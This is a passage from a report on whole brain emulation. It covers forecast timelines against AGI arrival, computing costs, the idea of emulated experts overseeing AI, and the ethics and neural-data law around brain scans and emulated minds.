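*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) gives earlier dates for less demanding models. It describes a coarse-grained "twin" of the mouse brain as feasible within five years, a primate twin within ten and a functional human twin within twenty. The neuroscientists whom Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed were far less optimistic.

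| Forecast | Small animal | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg (if it ever arrives) | – | – | 2064 (median) |
| Schons (optimistic) | 2029–2034 (fly or fish) | 2030s | Late 2040s |
| *NeuroAI and Beyond* (coarser twins) | – | 2031 | 2046 |
| Surveyed neuroscientists (medians) | 2045 (worm) | 2065 | 2125 |

If nobody has a validated fly or fish emulation by 2034, Schons's later dates will lose most of their support. He expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will have pooled data from many people, and a copy of a particular person to come later.

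### If advanced AI comes first

The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and sees essentially no overlap between that period and the dates for emulation. AI forecasters disagree more than this implies. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a roughly 60% chance that AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. As of July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032.

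The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. Its median expert expects AGI in 2050, and its median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of accurate predictions) expects it in 2047. Both forecasts assume that AGI arrives before 2100 and use a demanding definition of it, an AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

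AGI is more likely to arrive before emulation than after it. The two sets of dates overlap only if AI progress is slow and emulation goes as well as Schons hopes. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

AGI might then build an emulation quickly, since it could design experiments and trace neurons at little cost. Schons doubts that AI would speed up the whole process so much, because dozens of steps depend on earlier ones and many involve handling tissue. The memo estimates the time for three stages, which researchers would have to do largely in sequence:

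| Stage | Time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Cultured neurons take 1–3 months to mature |
| Scan, emulate and test a mouse | 2–4 months | Each correction takes weeks or months |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Tissue preparation and the number of microscopes |

The total is 7 to 20 months. The author thinks it could take about six months if simulations replace most experiments and everything works the first time, but could easily take more than a year.

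The last stage looks especially optimistic. A human scan would take 16,000 microscope-years by the memo's calculation, so finishing in two to four months would require 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes. Manufacturers now make a few hundred suitable ones a year. The calculation also assumes LICONN's resolution at ExA-SPIM's speed, a combination nobody has yet achieved. At LICONN's demonstrated pace, the scan would need more than 50 times as many microscopes.

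The first stage is the most uncertain. Biologists understand fairly well how a neuron responds over milliseconds, but not how its synapses change over hours and days. A million measurements of these changes would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many are necessary, so "about a year" is better read as a lower limit than as a forecast.

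### Which part arrives last

The order in which computing, scanning and neuroscience become advanced enough for emulation could matter as much as the date. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Laws and institutions would have time to adapt while there were only a few emulations. In Sandberg's model, the order affects how many emulations there are at the start.

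| Last to arrive | Emulations $1 million could run at first | Warning | Likely first emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 0.001 to 1 | Long, because animal emulations already work | A few, owned by whoever can afford the computers |
| Scanning | Often up to 1,000, possibly billions | Depends on how visible the scanning effort is | Many copies of the few people scanned |
| Neuroscience | Often up to 1,000, possibly billions | Perhaps none, because the field seems stuck | Many different people, if their scans already exist |

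The billions come from scenarios in which the brain turns out to be simple and computers have had decades to improve. Sandberg himself wasn't sure how seriously to take them.

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, more tentatively, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Scans of more people would then be ready to run when that understanding came, which would presumably make it harder for one owner, or copies of one person, to dominate. But this order also gives society the least warning, and so the least time to prepare for emulations.

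Control also depends on computer security. If computers are easy to hijack, whoever steals the most computing power could run the most emulations, and Eckersley and Sandberg expect the technology to destabilise international politics. If owners can protect their machines, open research and free software would make emulation safer. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour openness, but a company that keeps its brain data private has no reason to follow their advice.

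In Sandberg's 2014 model, computing was the last part to arrive in 56% of the simulated futures where emulation succeeded, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Those odds now look out of date, because existing machines can hold a human-sized network of simple neurons, while researchers still lack a faithful emulation of a worm and a map of a whole mouse brain. Unless emulation requires detail down to individual proteins, the brain data will probably come last. Each year of delay then increases the computing power available when the data arrive, so the early, gradual arrival of emulation that Eckersley and Sandberg preferred is becoming less likely.

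### How many emulations could run today

That surplus of computing is still small. The memo estimates that one emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 processors (20,000 is its central figure), mostly to hold its synapses in memory. It divides the world's total AI computing power, as forecast in *AI 2027*, by this requirement to estimate how many emulations could run.

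| End of year | H100 equivalents | Emulations using all of them | Emulations using 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 900 | 9 |
| 2026 | 40 million | 2,000 | 20 |
| 2027 | 100 million | 5,000 | 50 |

The central estimate is based on the assumption that programmers can delete many of the weakest synapses, but nobody has shown that doing so is harmless. Without these deletions, the estimated numbers of emulations would be halved.

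The memo also puts the practical limit on an emulation's thinking speed at about five times human speed. The model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so at ten times human speed the processors would have 10 microseconds to finish each step, and updating the neurons alone takes about 11.

At $2 an hour per processor, an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour to run, or $350 million a year. An hour of its thinking would cost $40,000 at human speed and $8,000 at the highest speed, compared with $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. One million dollars would pay for 25 hours, or about 0.003 emulations for a year. By Sandberg's measure, an emulation built today would therefore start out scarce and expensive, as it would if computing were the last part to arrive.

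These prices would matter less in the 2040s. If the price of computing halved every two years, an emulation that would cost $40,000 an hour today would cost about $39 an hour in 20 years. Memory may get cheaper more slowly, but the memo's comparison with human wages is convincing only if emulation arrives soon, which its author does not expect.

### Emulated people and the arrival of AI

Some people hope that emulated copies of trusted experts could work on AI safety at high speed or supervise AI systems during a critical period. This looks impractical because of the computing it would require. At the end of 2026, 1% of the world's AI computing could run 20 emulations at five times human speed. They would do the thinking of about 100 people, and hiring another 100 experts would be far cheaper. The same processors could run 25,000 to 50,000 copies of a leading AI model.

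The copies might not be trustworthy. Antidepressants, sleep loss and even small genetic differences can change how people think and feel, so an emulation whose synapses changed in slightly the wrong way might gradually become a different person. It could be, in the memo's words, "effectively drunk or insane". A project racing against AI would not have time to test for slow changes. The expert would also have to accept that the scan would kill them.

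80,000 Hours suggests that emulations might still be easier to understand than other AI. The memo disputes this because researchers can inspect and test language models extensively. But researchers can see a model's internal states without understanding its motives, so this part of the argument remains open.

The memo finds one situation in which emulated helpers might matter: governments agree to pause AI development, and the pause lasts just long enough for someone to build them. Suppose the pause has a probability h of collapsing each month, an emulation takes T months to build, and earlier research saves Δ months. The chance that this saving makes the difference is about

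hΔe^(−hT),

which is highest when h = 1/T. The author estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save about 0.3 months. With T = 12, the chance is at most 0.9%, and the memo uses 0.3%. It then assumes a 10% chance that emulations are useful for safety, a 10% chance that a pause is possible, and a reduction of ten percentage points in the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe if the emulations arrive in time. Multiplied together, these give a reduction of three in a million.

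The answer depends heavily on two probabilities that nobody can measure. It would be 25 times larger if both were 50% instead of 10%. The plan also requires very capable AI to build an emulation in a year. Governments would probably have paused AI development because they did not trust it, but they would be relying on that AI to build the emulated people meant to supervise it.

### Longer horizons, and the risks of copying

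The memo considers only the arrival of AGI and the development of superintelligence. Over a longer period, the case for emulation does not depend on it arriving before advanced AI. Researchers could still use emulations for medical experiments, and Schons wants to study how the firing of neurons produces personality. People who want to live on as software would value a faithful copy even if an AI could do their job better. But these benefits give little reason to rush, since safe and capable AI could help develop emulation later.

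80,000 Hours warns that emulations would not age or die, so a regime run by them could enforce its values indefinitely. Emulating people first might also put humanity through two dangerous transitions, one to emulations and another to more capable AI.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a society of emulations, or "ems", that dominate the economy because they can be very fast and owners can copy them cheaply. Some biological humans live on their investments. Scientific American's review, *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, calls this too optimistic and predicts that the ems will find a way to take that income as well. It also notes that Hanson's ems live in a few enormous cities, which a few bombs could destroy.

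Hanson expected emulations to do the work instead of other software because he thought people still create far more value than machines. As evidence, he told Gizmodo that employers still pay far more to "rent" people. That argument is much weaker if AGI comes first, because employers could use AI that costs less than an em. Today's processors are also too slow for his very fast ems, and there are only enough of these processors in the world to run a few thousand ems of any kind. Cheaper computing could remove the limit on the number of ems by the time anyone has a brain to copy.

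Copying could be dangerous even without an em economy. Someone who owned one loyal, capable emulation could run thousands of copies as officials, soldiers or hackers, and none of them would need to think faster than a person.

According to the review, there may be a case for delaying neuroscience and imaging research until people understand these risks better, but in the near term the benefits of the research probably outweigh the risks. Most of that research is done for patients and biologists, who would be harmed by a delay. A narrower restriction could cover only the steps that emulation alone requires, such as scanning an entire human brain at synaptic resolution, which no medical project currently needs.

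## Ethics and law of brain data and emulated minds

A law restricting scans of whole human brains would need to define brain data to include the connections between neurons. The neural-data laws passed so far protect recordings of brain activity, because legislators were thinking of headbands and implants. None of them covers emulations, so it is mostly philosophers who have considered how to treat an emulated animal or person.

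### Sandberg's rule

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed a principle of analogy for the treatment of virtual animals. As quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, researchers should "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original" and treat it accordingly. Under this principle, an experiment too painful to perform on a mouse may also be too painful to perform on an emulated mouse.

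The rule is a precaution and does not depend on emulations being conscious. Protecting a program that feels nothing wastes some time and money, but ignoring one that suffers could repeat the same cruelty in thousands of copies. When copying is easy, even a low probability of consciousness is not enough to dismiss the problem. Suppose researchers see a 10% chance that an emulated mouse feels pain, and they run a painful experiment on 1,000 copies. Either all the copies suffer or none do, but the expected harm equals that of hurting 100 real mice.

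Some moral theories would support a similar rule without assuming that emulations can suffer. Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* quotes Sandberg on "indirect" theories, which hold that animals themselves deserve no moral consideration but that our treatment of them affects humanity. On such a theory, tormenting a lifelike virtual mouse could be wrong because of its effect on the person doing it.

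Treating a worm model such as OpenWorm or BAAIWorm like a real worm, as the rule requires, would permit nearly everything, because biologists cut open, freeze and kill roundworms without asking an ethics committee. The rule also probably doesn't apply to these two models, since neither is a faithful emulation.

Eon has accepted part of the rule for its virtual fly. Andregg wrote that nobody knows what the fly experiences, and that the company was working to give it a rich environment, "not just a test box". But the main brain model is inactive unless stimulated, so it is hard to see how the fly could be bored. A more relevant precaution would be to avoid needlessly activating the neurons that detect heat and injury. Writhing would be poor evidence of pain, because the fly's movements come from trained controllers.

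A faithful mouse emulation would be the first serious ethical test. In a talk covered by Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg proposed giving virtual mice virtual painkillers. Researchers could imitate a drug by changing how its target receptors respond, but only in a model detailed enough to include those receptors. They could also restore the mouse from a copy saved before the experiment, which would remove its memory of the pain but not undo the pain. Sandberg acknowledged that developing accurate virtual animals will probably require experiments on real ones.

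### Whether digital hardware can be conscious

Functionalists think that mental states depend on how the brain's states respond to inputs and cause one another, not on what the brain is made of. If they are right, a faithful emulation would have the original's experiences. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes Tyler Bancroft's argument that brain cells are physical systems, mathematics can describe them to any precision, and computers can solve the equations, so we must consider the possibility that a simulated brain is conscious. This is a good argument that a computer could reproduce the brain's activity, but opponents deny that reproducing the activity is enough to produce experience.

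Under integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a single whole. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch conclude in *Consciousness* (2014) that a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain "would experience next to nothing". According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), this is because a conventional computer breaks down into many small causal parts, whatever software it runs. The same paper accepts that a silicon brain could be conscious if its physical causal structure closely resembled a natural brain's.

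In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. A critical reply, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, notes that he does not rule out consciousness in machines that are "in some relevant sense alive".

| View | Emulation on ordinary processors | Emulation on brain-like chips | What welfare rules should depend on |
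|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Conscious, if the model is faithful | Conscious, if the model is faithful | The software |
| Integrated information theory | Almost no experience | Possibly as conscious as the original | The hardware |
| Biological naturalism | Not conscious | Not conscious, unless the system is in some sense alive | Whether the system is alive |

Each view has a weakness. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel says in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* that it is often unclear which property of living things computers lack, or why it should matter. Functionalists have to say which functions matter for consciousness. Chomanski cites Eric Mandelbaum's suggestion that consciousness might arise from the exchange of information between electrical and chemical formats. If so, an emulation would have to copy the brain in much finer detail than supporters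 of emulation expect in order to be conscious.

Asking an emulation whether it is conscious would not settle the dispute. A faithful copy of somebody who says "I am conscious" will say the same, because it reproduces the processes that led the original to say it. Researchers will therefore have to choose a policy while theories of consciousness still conflict. Some protections require almost no money or effort, such as recording which pain pathways an experiment activates. Stronger ones have real drawbacks. Seth warned in Nautilus that caring about machines that only seem conscious could stop people from caring about others that are conscious.

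A laboratory that followed integrated information theory would also need to monitor hardware changes. Under that theory, a simulated mouse brain that cannot suffer on graphics processors could become able to suffer if it were moved to brain-like chips to save electricity.

### Consent and faulty versions

Becoming an emulation would almost certainly require a destructive scan, which Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* compares to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Besides consenting to the scan, the donor would need to decide how many copies anyone may run, who may edit them, and what should happen if the first attempt fails.

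A donor may not be able to consent on the emulation's behalf. If the emulation is the same person as the donor, it has already agreed and will remember agreeing, but if it is someone new, a stranger has agreed for it. For example, a donor might sign a contract promising ten years of unpaid work that the emulation would have to do. Courts refuse to enforce contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery, and the same limit should protect an emulation whichever view of identity is correct.

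The first human emulations will probably be faulty, which may be a more serious problem than consent. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued in 2003 that the first conscious machines could resemble infants deliberately engineered to have cognitive and emotional deficits. These machines would experience their deficits and have nobody to represent them on an ethics committee.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes an imaginary case set in 2080. A company that has emulated flies, mice and monkeys builds a human emulation called Emma from the averaged scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her processing is too incoherent for her to have beliefs or desires. Engineers adjust her by trial and error for the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, until she resembles someone dreaming or psychotic. She needs about another million years to become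 coherent. The company must then confine, watch and test her to make sure she is safe, and may change her goals.

Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating such systems and that developers should delay until they can avoid these wrongs. They do not present Emma as a prediction. Developers could reduce the danger by testing small circuits first and starting from one person's scan, because averaging thousands of brains is an especially unpromising way to make a coherent mind.

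Computing costs make Emma's ordeal impossible today. A year of human thought would cost about $350 million to compute, so a million years would cost $350 trillion. If the price halved every two years until 2080, a million years would then cost under $3 million. Cost may therefore no longer prevent this kind of suffering by the time anyone has the data to build a mind like Emma's.

Sandberg also saw a dilemma in what to do with failed emulations. If doctors must not let a severely ill person die, developers must not delete an emulation with the same illness. BioEdge quotes his worry about a large population of emulated "patients" who need computing power and have no realistic chance of a cure. Pausing them would use less computing power and preserve the chance of repair. Pausing looks acceptable for an emulation in constant distress, but less so for one that is impaired but content, because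 it would lose years with the people it knows.

### Copying, pausing and deletion

Emulations would depend on whoever controls their computers. Sandberg, quoted by Chomanski, points out that anyone with access could erase or alter them, or copy them without their knowledge. Chomanski calls this extreme vulnerability, meaning that someone needs a thing in order to live well and can get it from only one source, which is free to withhold it. Small children are in a similar position, but only until they grow up.

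Chomanski thinks that whether this makes it wrong to create emulations depends on how other people will behave. He imagines a genie who offers to let an embryo develop into a child, on condition that one man receives a device that can change the child's personality or kill the child. Accepting would be fine in a world where everybody always acts justly, but monstrous in a world of sadists. Real people fall in between, so the answer depends on institutions. Chomanski favours several competing institutions over a single central authority, because dependence on one provider makes the emulations so vulnerable.

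Being able to move between competing hosts would help an emulation leave an abusive one, as long as that host could not keep a copy. But every transfer gives another company the chance to make a copy, and a stolen copy might have no way to call for help. Competition would therefore need to come with inspections and secure hardware.

Deletion is also harder to judge than killing. Deleting an inactive backup that is identical to a running emulation destroys no unique experiences or memories. But if the copy has run separately for a year, deleting it destroys a year of somebody's life. Shores (2011) argues in *Misbehaving Machines* that an emulated person would diverge from the original over time, so the case against deletion should grow stronger the longer a copy runs.

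A 2010 Gizmodo article proposed a list of rights for conscious emulations, including the right to copy oneself and rights against unwanted shutdown, experiments and editing. Together, the rights to copy oneself and not to be shut down would let an emulation multiply without limit. If its numbers doubled every week, there would be about a million copies after 20 weeks, and somebody would have to run them all. The right to copy would therefore have to depend on being able to pay for the copies.

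### Whether the copy is the same person

On a psychological view of identity, people survive as long as their memories, character and plans continue in the right way, so an accurate emulation would be the person who was scanned. On a biological view, a person is a living organism. That organism dies during the scan, so the emulation is somebody new with the dead person's memories.

Copies are a problem for the psychological view. Let A be the original and B and C be two equally accurate emulations. If A = B and A = C, then B = C. But B and C can have different experiences and disagree, so they are two people. At least one of them is therefore not A, although neither has a better claim to be A than the other.

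Some philosophers answer that A survives only if there is exactly one copy. On this view, B's identity oddly depends on whether somebody in another building switches on C. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters in survival, and that having two successors with one's memories and character is about as good as ordinary survival.

The dispute matters most to the person deciding whether to undergo a destructive scan. Someone who accepts the biological view should regard the scan as death, however good the copy is. It matters much less for how others should treat the copy. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, by Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, argues that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. On this view, an emulation that thinks and feels as a human does would deserve the same protection as a human,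 whether or not it was the donor. Courts would still need a rule for property, debts and marriage, but they could adopt one without deciding whether the emulation is the donor.

### Neural-data law in late 2026

In 2021 Chile became the first country to give brain activity constitutional protection, with an amendment that requires the law to safeguard it and the information that comes from it. The Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023 in *Girardi v. Emotiv*. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, had bought a headset that records electrical brain activity from the scalp. Emotiv, the US company that makes it, kept his recordings and said it could use them for research in anonymous form. The court held that research use required his express consent, and it ordered Emotiv to delete his data. Chilean judgments formally bind only the parties, but this one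 shows that a court can enforce the amendment against a foreign company.

Five US states had neural-data laws by mid-2026, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*. The Colorado Sun (2025) reports that the bills in Colorado, California and Montana passed unanimously or nearly so. The table covers four of the five states and draws on comparisons in Mathews' *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States* (2025), Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* and Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026).

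| State | Data covered | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado (2024) | Measured activity of the brain, spinal cord or other nerves, if used or intended for identification | Express consent |
| California (2024) | The same kinds of activity, for any purpose, excluding data inferred from non-neural sources | Right to limit a business's use |
| Montana (2025) | The same kinds of activity, excluding downstream physical signs | Express consent, including for research use |
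| Connecticut (July 2026) | Activity of the brain and spinal cord only | Consent, unless the use is reasonably necessary |

Mondaq's *You Read My Mind* quotes Colorado's law, which places neural data within a broader category of "biological data" used "for identification purposes". This condition leaves a large gap, because a company that analyses brain recordings to infer someone's mood, without trying to identify them, could argue that the protection does not apply. However, Colorado's law covers organisations of any size, while California's applies only to businesses above certain thresholds.

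The United States has no federal neural-data law. In September 2025, Chuck Schumer and two other senators proposed the Management of Individuals' Neural Data (MIND) Act (The Machine Herald, 2026). It would direct the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, to study how the law should protect neural data and related data such as eye movements. The act itself would not give people new rights over their recordings, and Congress has not passed it.

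The SECURE Data Act, a US House bill described in *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), would replace state data-privacy laws with a single federal standard. It could override the protections for neural data in Colorado and California, because both states added them to their general privacy acts.

UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers neural data and other data that can reveal mental states. It calls for explicit consent and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. The recommendation is not legally binding on member states, so its influence will depend on national legislators.

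In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Solove (2026) argues that protecting neural data is not enough. The possibility of simulating people supports his argument, since a company could train a convincing imitation of someone on their messages and videos without recording their brain.

### A donated brain sample

Researchers mapped and published a cubic millimetre of cortex from an epilepsy patient, and their work illustrates how US research rules apply to tissue. These rules, known as the Common Rule, protect living people and information that can identify them. If surgeons remove tissue for treatment and researchers receive it without the patient's name, studying it may not count as research on a human subject.

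Tissue law regulates the sample but not the map made from it. Britain's Human Tissue Act, for example, covers material that contains human cells, and electron microscope images contain none. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural Organoids*, the Act also does not cover anything made from human cells outside the body, including neural organoids, which are small clumps of brain-like tissue grown in a laboratory.

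The state privacy laws would not help the patient either, because they protect measurements of neural activity, not structure, which is what a wiring map shows. But Colorado's law also covers data on biological properties, so it might apply if someone used the map to identify the patient.

The privacy risk from such a small piece of brain is slight. A whole brain would pose a greater risk, especially if future methods could read memories from it, because nobody can withdraw a dataset once thousands of people have downloaded it. The Common Rule and the European Union's data protection regulation would not apply if the donor were dead, so someone whose entire brain was mapped after death would have less privacy protection than a living person wearing a headband that records brain activity.

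Donors could fill part of the gap through consent forms. In discussing organoids, Santa Clara University's *Crossing Neural Boundaries* points out that donating cells for one purpose does not automatically permit other uses. A consent form for whole-brain donation should list mapping, open publication, building a working model, and running that model as separate choices.

### A reused brain scan

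Suppose a company downloads fMRI recordings from a university and uses them to train a commercial model. An ethics board will have reviewed the original study, and the participants may have agreed to data sharing. If the university removed their names, the company's use may not count as human-subjects research. The Common Rule also applies mainly to federally funded work, so a company spending its own money may need no review.

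Removing names does little to keep brain scans anonymous. In 2015 Emily Finn and colleagues used patterns of brain connectivity to match scans of 126 people taken on different days, and were right more than 90% of the time. A dataset like Stanford's, with a planned 140 hours per person, could make matching even easier.

Privacy law protects brain data unevenly. Medical privacy rules apply to health providers and their partners, and Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* notes that most data from consumer neurotechnology falls outside them. Colorado's neural-data rules would probably not apply to training a model, because training does not identify anyone. California's would apply only if the company were large enough and the data still counted as personal. Montana requires consent for research use, but a lawyer might argue that its law does not cover fMRI because it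 measures blood oxygen, a downstream sign of neural activity, and not the activity itself. That reading seems strained, though no court appears to have ruled on it. The Chilean decision is the most protective, since it required express consent even for anonymous research.

If a participant withdraws consent, deleting the recording does not remove what the model learned from it. In 2021 the FTC required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models trained on users' pictures without proper consent. The agency could seek the same remedy for brain data, but Antonopoulos points out in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that it judges unfair practices case by case and cannot directly regulate medical devices.

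### An emulated mouse

Animal-research law would cover the mouse only until the scan. Britain and the European Union protect living vertebrates, along with octopuses and their relatives. A laboratory there would need permission to operate on the mouse, record its brain and kill it, but the rules don't mention software.

The United States protects living mice less well. The Animal Welfare Act excludes mice bred for research, and a separate federal policy covers them only at institutions with public funding. A privately funded company could therefore record a mouse's brain activity, kill the mouse and scan its brain without any federal welfare review.

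Existing rules would encourage experiments on emulations, because regulators ask scientists to replace animals with other methods where they can, and a computer model counts as a replacement. This policy makes sense for today's models, but if a faithful emulation could suffer, it would shift suffering from animals to emulations, where nobody has to report it. A committee that approved a painful study on 50 mice would have no say if the same study were run 50,000 times on an emulated mouse.

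### Oversight, and the burden on ordinary neuroscience

Chomanski describes proposals on artificial consciousness, from Metzinger's outright ban on the research to milder safeguards. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* calls for safety review, transparency and accountability in emulation research, with oversight in place before it is needed. The foundation promotes emulation, so its framework is best treated as a starting point for outside regulators. For models that imitate people without copying their brains, *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (2026) suggests judging each use by its likely harm and proportionality, and considering whether there is permission to use the person's information.

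Scientists who grow organoids have made more progress on similar questions. They met at Asilomar, California, in November 2025, and the conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) covers animal welfare and what donors should know about the use of their cells. Emulation researchers could adopt much of its approach to consent, but they would have to add rules for copying, which organoid research does not need.

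One objection to rules aimed at emulation is that they would mostly burden researchers who are not pursuing it. Thousands of scientists simulate neurons to study epilepsy, vision or movement. If each needed a welfare review before running a program, research that helps patients would slow down and no animal or person would benefit. Strict consent rules could also hinder data sharing. Meta trained TRIBE v2 on scans from 720 people, and a duty to contact every participant before each reuse would make such collections very hard to maintain.

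A badly chosen threshold would make this worse. If regulators counted neurons, they would regulate CerebroSim, which has 86 billion randomly connected neurons and no body, and ignore a faithful emulation of a larval zebrafish with 100,000. A better test would cover models that include nearly the whole brain of a vertebrate, use that species' real wiring, control a body that sends sensations back, and change with experience. No existing model meets all four conditions, so the rule would burden nobody today. But developers could avoid review by leaving out one feature, such as learning, even though an animal that cannot form memories can still feel pain. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring a short public notice for any model that meets three conditions and a full review for any that meets all four.

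Rules for brain data should depend on how much of one person's brain the data describe. Data from small tissue samples and ordinary scans could remain open to researchers if donors give broad consent at the start and choose separately whether to allow commercial use. A complete map of a human brain should have controlled access and a named guardian who can refuse requests after the donor's death. Hardly any current research would need a guardian's permission, because nobody has yet made such a map.
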